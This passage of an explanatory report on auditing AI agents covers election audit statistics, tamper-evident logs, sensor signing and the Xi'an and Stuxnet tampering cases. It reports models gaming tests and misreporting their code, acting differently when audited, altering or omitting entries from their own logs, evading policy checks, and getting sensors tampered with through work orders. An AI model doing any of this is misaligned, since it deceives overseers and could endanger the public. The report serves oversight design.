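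It is uncertain how often agents would exploit such a leak. Zhu and colleagues planted text telling GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to break a rule unless it saw an audit notice. The model followed the instruction to some extent. A similar instruction based on timing had no effect. The researchers do not claim that any model behaves this way unprompted.

An AI system can be uncertain about whole tasks as well as single records. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* analyses what happens when the system cannot tell a real task from a test. An agent with aims of its own may sometimes reveal them during a test it mistakes for real work. It may also behave as its owner wants during real work, in case the work is a test.

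### What a penalty means for an AI system

An AI agent can be penalised, although it has no wages to lose and cannot go to prison. Its developer can give it a lower score during training, and the company that runs it can take away permissions, confine it to an isolated system or replace it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes an arrangement much like employment, in which an agent's budget and authority depend on its past reviews. The software enforces these limits and adds a short statement of the agent's current standing to its instructions, so the agent has this information while it works.

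A developer can set larger penalties than a court or an employer can. A court cannot collect more in fines than a person owns, and an employer who threatens harsh penalties for bad luck has to pay more to attract staff. A developer who writes the training objective faces neither limit and can set the penalty at 1,000g. But Gans and Holden concede that a nominal penalty need not change how the agent ranks its options. Training penalises only what the scorer catches, so a violation that goes unnoticed still earns its reward. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, a 2026 study that applied criminological theory to AI models, warns that training against a monitor can teach a model to hide its intentions.

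Loss of access has a different weakness, which is that it comes later. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) works through a case in which a reviewer looks at a block of n tasks and restricts the agent if any of them shows a warning sign. In one version each task has a 40% chance of showing it, so the restriction deters a violation worth g if

g ≤ δⁿ × [1 − 0.6ⁿ] × L

where L is what the restriction costs the agent and δ is the weight that the agent gives to the next period compared with the present one. Longer blocks catch more violations but postpone the penalty. If δ is 0.9, a block of three tasks works best, and L has to be about 1.75g. If δ is zero, no restriction deters anything. A clerk who expects to need a job next year has a δ well above zero. An agent whose run ends with the task may have no next period, unless its training has made it behave as though it had one.

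Concealment may also be less of a burden for an agent than for a person. A clerk who forges an invoice uses his own time and has to live with the worry, while an agent that forges a log uses the company's computers. If the agent's burden is zero instead of 0.2g, the required audit rate in the earlier example rises from 5.3% to 6.7%.

Models also differ in how they trade off violation and concealment. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, models could cheat on programming tasks by writing code that satisfied only the tests or by editing the test file against instructions. The researchers recorded every action in a log the models could not reach. Kimi K3 cheated about as often as Qwen, but it clearly explained the conflict in 84% of the cases where it cheated, while Gemini 3.6 Flash never explained it clearly. Across all the models, clear explanations made up only 30% of the accounts.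 In over 20%, the model presented its code as meeting the specification when it did not.

An audit rate that deters one model may therefore have no effect on its replacement. The utility could test this by copying Olken's design. It would announce that some randomly chosen treatment works are certain to be audited, keep the usual audit rate at the others, and compare the agents' chlorine records at both groups with readings from a meter the agents cannot access.

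## Paper ballots and risk-limiting election audits

In many elections, voters mark paper ballots, and a computer counts them and reports the totals. Those totals can look normal even when the software is faulty, but people can still read the ballots. In a risk-limiting audit, they read randomly chosen ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they never get that evidence, they count every ballot by hand.

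Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, want voting systems to be "software independent", meaning that an undetected software error cannot cause an undetectable error in the outcome. Paper makes this possible because the voter checks it before any computer counts it. A later software fault does not change the paper, so auditors can find a wrong winner without knowing what went wrong in the software. The best record is a ballot the voter marked by hand, because voters might not look at a slip printed by a machine. A touchscreen without paper leaves nothing to audit.

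The example utility's auditor wanted to know how many records were false. An election auditor only needs to know who won, so a few thousand misread ballots don't matter if the margin is 100,000 votes. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will let a wrong reported outcome stand. At a 5% risk limit, an audit of a wrong outcome has at least a 95% chance of ending in a full hand count, which corrects it. This does not mean that 5% of audited results are wrong. If the reported winner really won, the audit cannot overturn the result, because only a full hand count can replace it.

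### Polling the ballots

Officials first agree on rules for reading unclear marks and write a ballot manifest, the list from which the audit draws its sample. If the manifest lists batches of 230, 312 and 280 ballots, ballot 254 is the 24th in the second batch. Officials then roll dice in public and feed the digits into a published random-number generator, which selects the ballots to check. Anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same selection, but nobody could have known it before the roll.

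The simplest kind of audit, ballot polling, uses nothing from the computer except the reported result. Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012), in *BRAVO*, developed the best-known test for it. With two candidates, it works like this:

1. Let s be the winner's reported share of the valid votes, and set a running product T to 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random and read it.
3. If it shows a vote for the reported winner, multiply T by 2s. If it shows a vote for the loser, multiply T by 2(1 − s). Otherwise leave T alone.
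4. If T has reached 1 divided by the risk limit, stop and confirm the result. If not, draw another ballot.

Officials can give up and count everything at any point, since this never raises the risk.

Suppose the computer reports a 55–45 win and the risk limit is 5%. Each vote for the winner multiplies T by 1.1, each vote for the loser multiplies it by 0.9, and the audit stops when T reaches 20. If 330 of the first 600 ballots are for the winner and 270 are for the loser, T is 20.2 and the audit stops. If the ballots split 300–300, T is about 0.05 and the audit continues.

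The auditor can look at T after every ballot without weakening the test. Suppose the candidates tied. Each ballot is then equally likely to multiply T by 1.1 or 0.9, which averages to 1, so T behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game without borrowing. She has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the reported winner actually lost, the game is worse than fair and her chance is smaller. *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) uses the same fact, known as Ville's inequality, to calculate a lower bound on the winner's share that stays valid throughout the audit. The audit can stop once the bound rises above one half.

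Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2019), in *RAIRE*, give the formula for the average number of ballots that BRAVO needs when the reported result is accurate:

[ln(1/α) + 0.5 ln(2s)] / [p₁ ln(2s) + p₂ ln(2 − 2s)]

Here α is the risk limit, and p₁ and p₂ are the winner's and loser's shares of all ballots. At a 5% risk limit, this comes to 608 ballots for a 10-point margin and about 60,000 for a 1-point margin. *DiffSum* (Rivest, 2015) gives a simpler formula, 2 ln(1/α)/m², where m is the margin. For the same two margins, it gives 599 and 59,915 ballots.

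As with fixed-size samples, the number of ballots cast hardly affects how many a polling audit needs to check. Barack Obama won 61.1% of California's 13.7 million votes in 2008, and Lindeman and Stark calculate that a polling audit at a 10% risk limit could have confirmed his win with roughly 97 ballots, about 24 of them from Los Angeles County. Across 255 state presidential contests between 1992 and 2008, Lindeman and colleagues found a median expected sample of 307 ballots.

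Officials can't safely plan around an average, though, because an audit with an unlucky sample can take much longer. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) estimates how many ballots each state would have had to draw in 2016 for a 90% chance of finishing in one round. With BRAVO, Alabama would have needed 181 ballots for its 28.75% margin, and Florida would have needed 96,608 for its 1.24% margin. The paper's own test, designed for auditors who fetch ballots in large rounds instead of one at a time, would have roughly halved both figures. Some tests of this kind require officials to fix the size of every round before they start. Rhode Island's Board of Elections has used a more flexible test, described in *PROVIDENCE* (2022).

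### Comparing ballots with the computer's readings

If the computer provides its reading of each ballot, auditors need to examine far fewer ballots. They first check that the readings add up to the reported totals. Then they draw ballots at random and compare each with the computer's reading of it.

An error that flattered the winner is an overstatement. If the computer counted a blank ballot for the winner, it overstated the margin by one vote; if it counted a vote for the loser as one for the winner, it overstated the margin by two. An understatement is an error in the other direction. At a 10% risk limit, Lindeman and Stark allow the audit to stop after n ballots if

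n ≥ [4.8 + 1.4 × (o₁ + 5o₂ − 0.6u₁ − 4.4u₂)] / m

where o₁ and o₂ count the one-vote and two-vote overstatements, u₁ and u₂ count the understatements, and m is the margin in votes divided by the number of ballots cast. With a 5% margin and no discrepancies, 96 ballots are enough. A one-vote overstatement adds 28 and a two-vote overstatement adds 140.

The 4.8 is approximately 2.078 × ln(10). At a 5% risk limit it becomes 2.078 × ln(20), or 6.225, so an audit that finds no errors needs 6.225/m ballots, which is 63 for a 10-point margin and 623 for a 1-point margin. Stark's *Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit* gives about 125 for a 5-point margin, which agrees with the formula.

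The detection formula for fixed-size samples gives nearly the same numbers. Suppose the computer reported that Alice won by 10 points when Bob actually won. Misreading one Bob vote as an Alice vote shifts the margin by two votes, so the computer must have misread at least 5% of the ballots. It takes about 3/0.05, or 60, draws to have a 95% chance of finding at least one misread ballot. For a 1-point margin, it takes about 600. The published figures are slightly higher because the test must be able to recover from an occasional error.

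| Reported margin | Average ballots by polling | Ballots by comparison, if no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 153 | 32 |
| 10 points | 608 | 63 |
| 5 points | 2,415 | 125 |
| 1 point | about 60,000 | 623 |
| 0.1 points | about 6 million | 6,226 |

All figures assume a 5% risk limit and a two-candidate contest with no blank ballots. Halving the margin doubles the number of ballots a comparison audit needs and quadruples the number a polling audit needs. In a close race, a polling auditor learns very little about who won from one ballot, whereas a comparison auditor learns whether the computer read that ballot correctly.

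In November 2011, Merced, California, elected a mayor using a voting system that could not report how it had read each ballot. Lindeman and Stark describe how the county audited the result anyway. It scanned all 7,120 ballots, and Kai Wang, a graduate student, wrote software to read the images. His totals were slightly higher than the official ones but gave the same winners, with a margin of 192 votes in the mayoral race. The auditors posted his readings online before drawing the sample, so that anyone could check that the readings did not change. Four people then supplied two digits each for the random seed used to draw the sample. The auditors pulled 198 ballots, and every one matched Wang's reading. Nobody had to trust his software, because the check against the paper ballots showed that it had very probably identified the right winners. Since the official system had named the same winners,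 its outcome was very probably right too.

### Other elections as tests of averages

BRAVO suits a contest in which the candidate with more votes wins, but many elections use other rules. *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark, 2020) presents SHANGRLA, a method that reduces a wide range of them to the question of whether the average of a list of numbers is greater than one half.

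To check that Alice beat Bob, the auditor scores each ballot 1 if it is for Alice, 0 if it is for Bob and 1/2 if it is for neither. Alice beat Bob if and only if the average score is above 0.5. For example, if 4,000 of 10,000 ballots are for Alice and 3,500 are for Bob, the average is (4,000 + 1,250)/10,000, or 0.525. If Alice needs more than two thirds of the valid votes to win, the auditor scores a vote for her as 0.75 instead of 1, and the average must still be above 0.5.

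For three seats and five candidates, the auditor runs six tests to check that each of the three winners beat each of the two losers. The audit stops only when all six have passed. If one of the three did not win, at least one test checks a false claim, and that test has at most a 5% chance of passing. The auditor therefore doesn't need a limit stricter than 5% for each test.

Ranked ballots are harder to audit because the count eliminates candidates one by one. In an example from Blom and colleagues, a candidate with 26,000 first preferences loses to one with 15,000, who picks up enough votes from eliminated rivals to win 30,000 to 26,000. Auditors can test a smaller set of claims instead of confirming every elimination, for example that one candidate leads another once certain others are out. If all the claims are true, the reported winner is correct. But the right person can win even when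 one of the claims is false, and the audit can then end in a full count.

SHANGRLA also covers comparison audits. If the reported margin is 10%, a ballot that the computer read correctly scores 1/1.9, or 0.526. A ballot with a one-vote overstatement scores 0.263, and one with a two-vote overstatement scores 0. The average score is above one half only if the reported winner won. If the computer made no errors, every ballot scores 0.526, and the auditor reaches a conclusion quickly.

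Another weakness of BRAVO is that it relies on the reported share. Suppose the computer reports 60% for a candidate who really won with 52%. The multipliers are then 1.2 and 0.8, and after 1,000 typical ballots T is about 0.000005, so the audit will almost certainly end in a full hand count that confirms her victory. *ALPHA* (2022) presents a test that re-estimates the winner's share before each draw, using the ballots auditors have already read. The gamble remains fair because the estimate is set before anyone sees the next ballot. BRAVO is a special case in which the estimate never changes. ALPHA also works for stratified samples and for draws without repeats, which BRAVO cannot handle.

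### When the paper cannot be trusted

An audit can confirm the wrong winner if someone replaces a box of ballots beforehand. Lindeman and Stark therefore want officials to check the chain of custody first, by showing that they followed their procedures for protecting the ballots. They write that the audit "might be mere theater" without convincing evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots.

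An audit can still work with missing ballots if officials know the maximum number of ballots that could exist. Stark assumes the worst about each missing ballot. In a simple contest, this means subtracting one vote from the winner's margin for each one, so an audit could still confirm a 500-vote win with 100 ballots missing, but not with 600. Without an upper limit on the number of ballots, any number could be missing and any candidate could have won.

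The easiest way to get that number is from the voting system, but that is the system being audited. A 2018 pilot in California ran into this problem. According to Verified Voting's *Orange County, CA* (2020), building the ballot list without relying on the voting system can be difficult. Printing numbers on the ballots does not solve the problem either, because two ballots might carry the same number. The audit in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) includes a check for duplicates and sets aside part of the risk limit for the chance that this check fails.

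Ballot-marking devices, which print a ballot from the choices a voter makes on a screen, create a more serious problem. If the machine prints the wrong name and the voter doesn't notice, the paper and the count agree but are both wrong, much like McKesson's forged invoices. Stark cites experiments that Bernhard and colleagues published in 2020, in which voters rarely checked the printout or noticed errors in it, even after spoken instructions, written instructions and signs had told them to check.

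A few alert voters would not be enough to expose a faulty machine. In a contest with 100,000 ballots and a 1-point margin, the machine can reverse the result by changing just over 500 votes. If one affected voter in 20 notices, about 25 people complain. Each can have a fresh ballot, but nobody can tell whether the machine made the mistake or the voter pressed the wrong name, so officials may attribute all 25 complaints to voter error. Stark concludes that an audit of such printouts can limit the risk of a wrong count but not the risk of a wrong winner.

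### Close contests, costs and adoption

Even with a perfect paper record, confirming a close result can require a sample almost as large as a full count. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) applies two methods that check whole batches of ballots to Israel's parliamentary elections, where a few thousand votes can move a seat from one pair of parties to another. The smallest such margin in 2020 was 3,042 votes, or 0.07%. One method needed 35% of the ballots to confirm the result, and the other needed 99%. In 2021, a single margin of 367 ballots raised the better method's requirement from about 32% to 85%. *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (Blom, Budurushi and colleagues, 2021) reports the same problem in the German state of Hesse. Checking the seats each party wins outright took a reasonable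 number of ballots, but checking the last few seats, which depend on fractions of a seat, took large samples.

Audits are hard to budget for because the workload depends on the margin, which nobody knows until the votes are counted. If two people working together take two minutes to find and read each ballot, checking 63 ballots takes about four hours of staff time and checking 60,000 takes 4,000 hours. Officials might also have to do that work before a legal deadline for certifying the result.

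Comparing individual ballots with their machine readings would keep most audits small, but few jurisdictions can do it. Stark explains that many voting systems do not produce a reading for every ballot, or cannot link it to the paper without endangering the secrecy of the vote. Auditing batches instead requires counting many more ballots, since a random sample of 100 ballots can be almost as informative as 100 whole precincts. Georgia's 2022 audit counted more than 231,000 ballot cards, although a batch audit of that contest should have needed only about 103,000.

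Stark's solution is to make up the missing readings. If a precinct reported 900 votes for Alice and 100 for Bob, the auditors record every ballot there as a net 0.8 of a vote for Alice. Each record is wrong, but together they add up to the precinct's reported margin of 800 votes, and whether Alice won depends only on the total error. By his estimate, about 1,300 cards would have been enough in Georgia. The method reduces the sample most where neighbours vote alike, because the made-up readings are then nearly right.

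Colorado was supposed to begin risk-limiting audits in 2014, according to Lindeman and Stark. Blom and colleagues report audits in more than 50 of its counties in 2017. Georgia passed its audit law in 2019 and planned to sample ballots from the 2020 presidential election. Officials instead counted every presidential ballot by hand, according to the article *Fight to Vote*, and the official results changed slightly. By early 2020, according to Stark, Colorado, Nevada, Rhode Island and Virginia required the audits by law, and California and Washington allowed them. By August 2022, *ALPHA* counted 15 states that required or allowed them. A state can allow these audits without any county running one, so the count probably overstates how much auditing takes place.

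### What an AI-run process would need

The mathematics does not depend on votes. An auditor could use it on the output of any AI system if four things exist:

1. A record that a person checked before the AI system handled it.
2. A fixed set of these records, with an upper limit on their number that does not come from the AI system.
3. A precise claim that is true or false of the whole set and that would survive a few errors.
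4. A full count that people can carry out if the sample does not settle the matter.

Suppose the example utility's agents schedule repairs and report how many succeeded. After each repair, the customer ticks "fixed" or "not fixed" on a numbered paper card and puts it in a locked box that only human staff can open. The agents later scan the 20,000 cards from one year and report that 96% are marked "fixed". The regulator requires more than 90%.

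That claim is false only if the agents misreported at least 6% of the cards, or 1,200. The auditor collects the agents' reading of every card, checks that the readings add up to 96%, and only then rolls dice to choose 49 cards. If the agents had misreported 6%, the chance of all 49 matching would be less than 5%. If any card fails to match, clerks count all 20,000, which would take one person about two weeks at 15 seconds a card. The printer's invoice shows how many cards exist, and the auditor counts each missing one as "not fixed". If 1,300 were missing and 96% of the rest said "fixed", the true figure could be as low as 89.8%, and the utility could not claim to have met the standard. Customers also have to fill in the cards themselves, because a card that a technician ticked "fixed" and the customer signed without looking would be no better than a machine-printed ballot.

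Chlorine dosing meets none of the four conditions. Nobody observes the chlorine level before the probe measures it. An agent may control the schedule that determines the number of readings. The water is gone within hours, so a full count could only reread the controller's memory. The most important claim, that chlorine never fell below the limit, has no margin because one low reading makes it false. A looser claim, such as that chlorine was within limits for 99% of the year, would have a margin but would not solve the other problems.

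## Tamper-evident logs and signed sensor data

An auditor checking a past chlorine reading has only a number in a file, with no paper record to compare it to. The utility may not be able to stop an agent from changing that number, but it can store its records in a tamper-evident log, where any later change can be detected.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Tamper-evident logs rely on hashes, short fingerprints that the utility can publish before an audit. The usual hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, and the same file always gives the same hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

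In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the hash before it. If H is the hash function and r₁ to r₈ are eight records, then c₁ = H(r₁), c₂ = H(c₁, r₂), and so on up to c₈. A change to r₃ alters c₃ and every hash after it, so an auditor who has kept c₈ will notice the change when she recomputes the chain. But even to check only r₃, she needs every later record too. For an early record in a file of a million, she would need nearly the whole file.

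A Merkle tree makes it much cheaper to check one record. The log's software first hashes the eight records separately, which gives h₁ to h₈, and then combines the hashes in pairs:

- h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄), h₅₆ = H(h₅, h₆) and h₇₈ = H(h₇, h₈)
- h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄) and h₅₆₇₈ = H(h₅₆, h₇₈)
- root = H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈)

The root is 32 bytes long, however many records there are. Suppose r₃ is the low chlorine reading from 03:10, and the auditor has the root. To prove that r₃ is in the log, the operator gives her the record and an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. She hashes r₃ to get h₃, combines that with h₄ to get h₃₄, adds h₁₂ to get h₁₂₃₄, and adds h₅₆₇₈ to get a root. If it matches hers, r₃ is in the log exactly as it was when the operator computed the root. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a million records needs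 at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added records to the end of the log. Suppose the auditor saved the root, H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆), when the log held six records. Once the log has eight, the operator sends her h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈. She recomputes the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all three. If both match, the first six records are unchanged and in the same order. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) gives the maximum length of such a proof, which is 21 hashes for a million records.

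### Why an outsider must hold the root

These checks can't detect tampering by agents that also keep the root. An agent that changes r₃ can recompute h₃, h₃₄, h₁₂₃₄ and the root, then give the auditor a log that passes every test. That takes four hashes here and at most 21 in a log of a million records, which is almost no work for a computer.

The utility therefore has to send each root to an outside witness, who keeps it where neither the agents nor the utility can change it. The witness doesn't have to read any records. A regulator who received a root every hour would store 768 bytes a day. The agents could still change any record made since the last root was sent. With hourly roots, that would be up to about 114 records at any time, and sending roots more often would reduce the number.

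### Certificate Transparency

The best-known system of this kind, Certificate Transparency, protects websites. When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site's cryptographic key. Browsers accept certificates from many authorities, so a break-in at one can endanger sites that have never dealt with it. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Engineers who worked at Google at the time designed Certificate Transparency in response, according to the blog Educated Guesswork.

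In Laurie and colleagues' specification, an authority sends each new certificate to a public log. The log's server returns a signed timestamp, a promise to add the certificate to its Merkle tree within a fixed time. The website must present this timestamp with the certificate, and browsers must reject any certificate that lacks one. The server periodically adds the new certificates to the tree and signs the new root.

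Programs called monitors then download the new entries and check the consistency proofs. Companies, subscription services and individuals run monitors, according to the Certificate Transparency project's website. A bank that finds a certificate it never ordered can have it withdrawn. The log doesn't prevent false certificates, and it helps only if someone reads it and acts. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a formal analysis, allows for a monitor that receives a certificate and does nothing about it.

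The rule for browsers gives authorities a strong reason to log everything, because browsers would reject any false certificate kept out of the log. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (O'Brien, Westerbaan and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the public logging into the certificate itself, partly because separate signatures take up more space when they are designed to resist quantum computers. The example utility could copy the browsers' rule by setting its dosing pumps to refuse any command without a signed timestamp from an outside log. An agent could still order the wrong dose, but there would be a record of the order.

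A dishonest log operator can still keep two trees. *CertLedger* (2018) describes how an attacker with a false certificate and control of a log could leave the certificate out of the public tree and put it in a second one. The victim's browser receives the second tree's signed root and a valid inclusion proof, while the monitors receive the public tree's root and valid consistency proofs. Every check passes, so nobody notices the false certificate.

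To catch this, people have to compare the roots they receive. A log kept honestly has only one root for a given number of entries, so two different signed roots for the same number prove that the operator was dishonest. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) develops ways for a log's users to share roots with one another. Some policies also spread the risk by requiring two or more signed timestamps per certificate. A draft standard from the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, describes this requirement as common. At the utility, the auditor and the regulator should compare roots through a channel the agents don't handle, such as a phone call.

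A check can fail even when the operator has not cheated. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* points out that someone who controls the network could replay an old message from an honest log and make an inclusion test fail. A signed root should therefore come with the time and the number of entries, as it does in Certificate Transparency.

*F-PKI* (2021) explains that it is also hard to prove that something is absent from a tree that stores records in order of arrival. To confirm that the log contains no alarm override from a particular night, the auditor would have to check all of that night's entries. Another kind of tree has a fixed place for every possible entry, so the operator can prove that a place is empty. *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, describes systems that combine both kinds of tree. The utility could use a simple version with 525,600 places,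 one for each minute of the year. A missing chlorine reading would leave an empty place that anyone could find.

### Logs of what agents do

Qin, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) report that AI agents can alter the logs of their own activity. The utility should therefore keep its log where the agents have no permission to alter it, as OpenAI did with the transcripts it stored elsewhere during the Hugging Face incident. An agent's account should let it add entries, but not edit or delete them, change the logging software, or choose which root goes to the witness.

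These limits protect entries after the agent has written them, but the agent can still leave something out. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that needs a user's approval before it emails certain attachments. It sends two emails with approval and a third without, and it leaves the third out of its log. The log is then identical to that of an agent that sent only two. But a mail gateway run by another team also recorded the third email, so comparing the two records in both directions would reveal it. The paper warns that agents often record the approvals they receive too, so the auditor should get those records from the system that granted the approvals.

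Even an accurate log entry can lack the detail needed to judge the agent's action. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent evaded the rule. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes anchoring agents' logs on a blockchain as the outside witness, aims to preserve the whole sequence, including what the agent looked up, which policy the software checked and which person it consulted.

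Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed had any form of tamper-evident or cryptographically protected record. Checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds. For the utility's million records, that would come to about 2.3 hours over a year. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns tamper-evidence and log protection to the organisations that deploy agents, and asks developers to build the logging itself.

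### Signing at the sensor

A Merkle tree protects a chlorine reading only after the witness has the root. By then the reading may already have passed through a controller, a network and an agent. If the instrument signs the reading itself, the protection starts earlier. Signing uses two linked keys: a private key to make signatures, and a public key that anyone can use to check them. At the utility, it could work like this:

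1. A protected chip inside the instrument generates the two keys, and the private one never leaves it. The manufacturer issues a certificate that links the public key to the instrument's serial number.
2. At 03:10 the instrument combines the chlorine reading with its serial number, the time and a running count.
3. The chip hashes this message and signs the hash.
4. The auditor hashes the message again and uses the public key to check the signature. She also checks that the manufacturer has not withdrawn the certificate.

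The running count helps her find deletions. If the file skips from reading 41,207 to reading 41,248, forty readings are missing, even if an agent had an excuse for discarding them.

The chip should sign the probe's raw current and the calibration settings as well as the concentration. If it signs only the concentration, an agent that controls the settings can change them and get false readings with valid signatures.

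An agent might also be able to change the instrument's clock, but the witness can limit how much this falsifies the timing of readings. If the witness received a root at 04:00, every reading under that root existed by 04:00. The witness can also send the instrument a new random number at 03:00 to include in its messages. A reading with that number cannot have been signed before 03:00.

### Cameras and the C2PA standard

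Some cameras sign the photographs they take. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes a standard for attaching a signed history to a picture. The camera hashes the image, adds details such as the time and the camera model, and signs the result. Editing software that follows the standard can add its own signed list of changes. Anyone can then check whether the picture has changed since the last signature. But the history is easy to remove, so a picture without one may still be genuine.

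Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera in August 2025. Within weeks, a user showed that the camera could combine a picture from another source into an image in multiple-exposure mode and sign the result as an authentic photograph. In September Nikon suspended the service and withdrew the certificates it had issued. The flaw also cast doubt on genuine photographs, because a valid signature alone could not show whether the whole image had come through the camera's lens.

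The camera itself signed the false picture, so the trick did not require stealing the private key. The utility's instruments could have the same weakness, because an agent that can't read the key may still be able to send the chip a number to sign. The chip should therefore accept readings only over a direct connection from the probe.

### Four grades of evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade evidence by the strongest adversary it can withstand.

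| Grade | Evidence | Who could still falsify it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | The agent, or anyone with control over it |
| 1 | Logs that the agent's provider controls | The provider, or the company that runs the agent |
| 2 | Signed records in a Merkle tree, with the root held by an outside witness | A provider that invents a record before it enters the tree |
| 3 | Records made inside attested hardware | Someone who breaks the hardware's own protection |

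Attested hardware runs a program in a sealed part of the processor and signs a statement of which program and settings it used. An auditor can compare this statement with the version the company published. As Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge, the statement does not show that the program behaved correctly. If the published program wrongly treats low readings as probe faults, its records can still receive grade 3.

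A conclusion gets the grade of the weakest record it depends on. Suppose the chlorine readings are grade 2, but the auditor dismisses forty low ones because an agent wrote that the probe was faulty. Her conclusion that the water was safe is then grade 0.

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the grades to a case in which an AI agent checks a company's purchases and someone at the company later rewrites its list of suspicious invoices. An auditor with grade 0 or 1 evidence can't detect the change, but one with grade 2 evidence can, because the change breaks a proof. In their calculations, even an auditor appointed by a regulator and using separate AI tools catches none of these changes if she reads only the provider's logs. When they add records that were false from the start, no audit with evidence below grade 3 catches the false records. Both results follow from the model's assumptions about what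 each grade can reveal, and the model leaves out auditors who run their own tests. For example, a technician with a handheld chlorine meter might expose an invented reading whatever the grade of the log.

The EU's AI Act requires less than grade 2. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that it requires high-risk systems to log events automatically but does not require the logs to be tamper-evident. The UK government's September 2026 toolkit for managing AI risks in the public sector has the same gap.

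### Intact records of part of what happened

A record can earn the highest grade and still cover only part of an event. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite figures from Certisyn, a verification company that checked its own register of 3,413 public web addresses. Its software read each page and stored a hash of it, but stopped reading at 8,388,608 bytes. Certisyn had to exclude 82 addresses because the software might have read only part of the page. For 74 of these, it had read exactly the maximum. For the other eight, it had cut off a compressed file that expanded past the limit. Each hash was correct for what the software had read, and someone could have signed it and sent it to a witness even if part of the page was missing.

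The register included 298 pages whose hash had changed between readings, and 294 of them were the same size as before. Comparing file sizes, the obvious way to look for missing data, would therefore have missed almost all of these changes. These figures come from one company's report on its own system, so they show that the problem occurs but not how common it is elsewhere.

The same thing could happen at the utility if a program exported the controller's readings for the year but stopped at 500,000 rows. The file would lack the last 25,600 readings, which is almost 18 days, and its signature would still be valid. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to state whether the program finished reading the data, what source the record was drawn from, and what was left out and why. Without that statement, an auditor should draw conclusions only about the part the record covers. The statement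 needs checking too, because an agent could write it incorrectly.

Signatures can't prove that an instrument recorded everything it should have. If an agent sets the instrument to take no readings between 03:00 and 04:00, the running count shows no gap, because it includes only readings that were taken. The timestamps jump, but the auditor can tell that readings are missing only if she knows how often the instrument should have taken them. She therefore needs a schedule that the agents can't change.

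### The blocked air monitors in Xi'an

A signature also cannot prove that nobody has tampered with the conditions at the sensor. In early 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an, in north-western China, blocked the air sampler at an automatic air-quality station with cotton yarn. One of them had kept a key to the station. The station sent hourly readings to the national monitoring centre, and the yarn made its pollution readings too low.

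Officials used cotton to make the station's instruments produce false readings, so they did not have to change any numbers afterwards. If the instruments had signed their readings, the signatures would have been valid, and a Merkle tree would have preserved the false readings unchanged. The national centre became suspicious during a routine review because the station's figures were unusually low. A court later convicted several officials of damaging a computer information system.

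An AI agent can't put cotton in an air sampler itself, but it may be able to issue a work order that leads a person to tamper with a sensor. At the utility, it could ask a technician to move the outlet probe closer to the dosing point, where the chlorine level is higher. The technician might see nothing odd in the request. The probe would then send correctly signed readings that were higher than the actual chlorine level in the water leaving the works.

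## Physical instruments outside the control system

The officials in Xi'an changed the air that reached the instrument and left the monitoring software alone. Software can also replace a sensor's correct readings before anyone sees them. The makers of Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, designed it to do this at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, so that the control room would show normal readings while the machinery wore out.

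### Normal readings during an attack

Natanz enriches uranium in centrifuges, whose fragile rotors spin at about 63,000 revolutions a minute. Industrial controllers, which are small computers without screens, read the sensors and operate the valves and motors. The control room displays get their numbers from these controllers. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) analyzed Stuxnet's code and found two attacks on the rotors.

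The earlier attack raised the gas pressure. The code recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values, then repeated them in a loop until the attack ended. The operators' screens, the alarm software and the plant's own control program all received the loop, so neither the operators nor the software reacted. Langner believes, but is not certain, that the code also changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that the devices that release excess gas would treat any pressure as normal.

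The attackers had aimed this at the protection system at Natanz, which isolated failing centrifuges and relieved pressure. That system was separate from the one that set the rotor speeds, but both ran on programmable controllers that an engineer's infected laptop could reprogram. According to Langner, industrial safety systems have extra safeguards against breakdowns, but those safeguards were not designed to withstand an attack.

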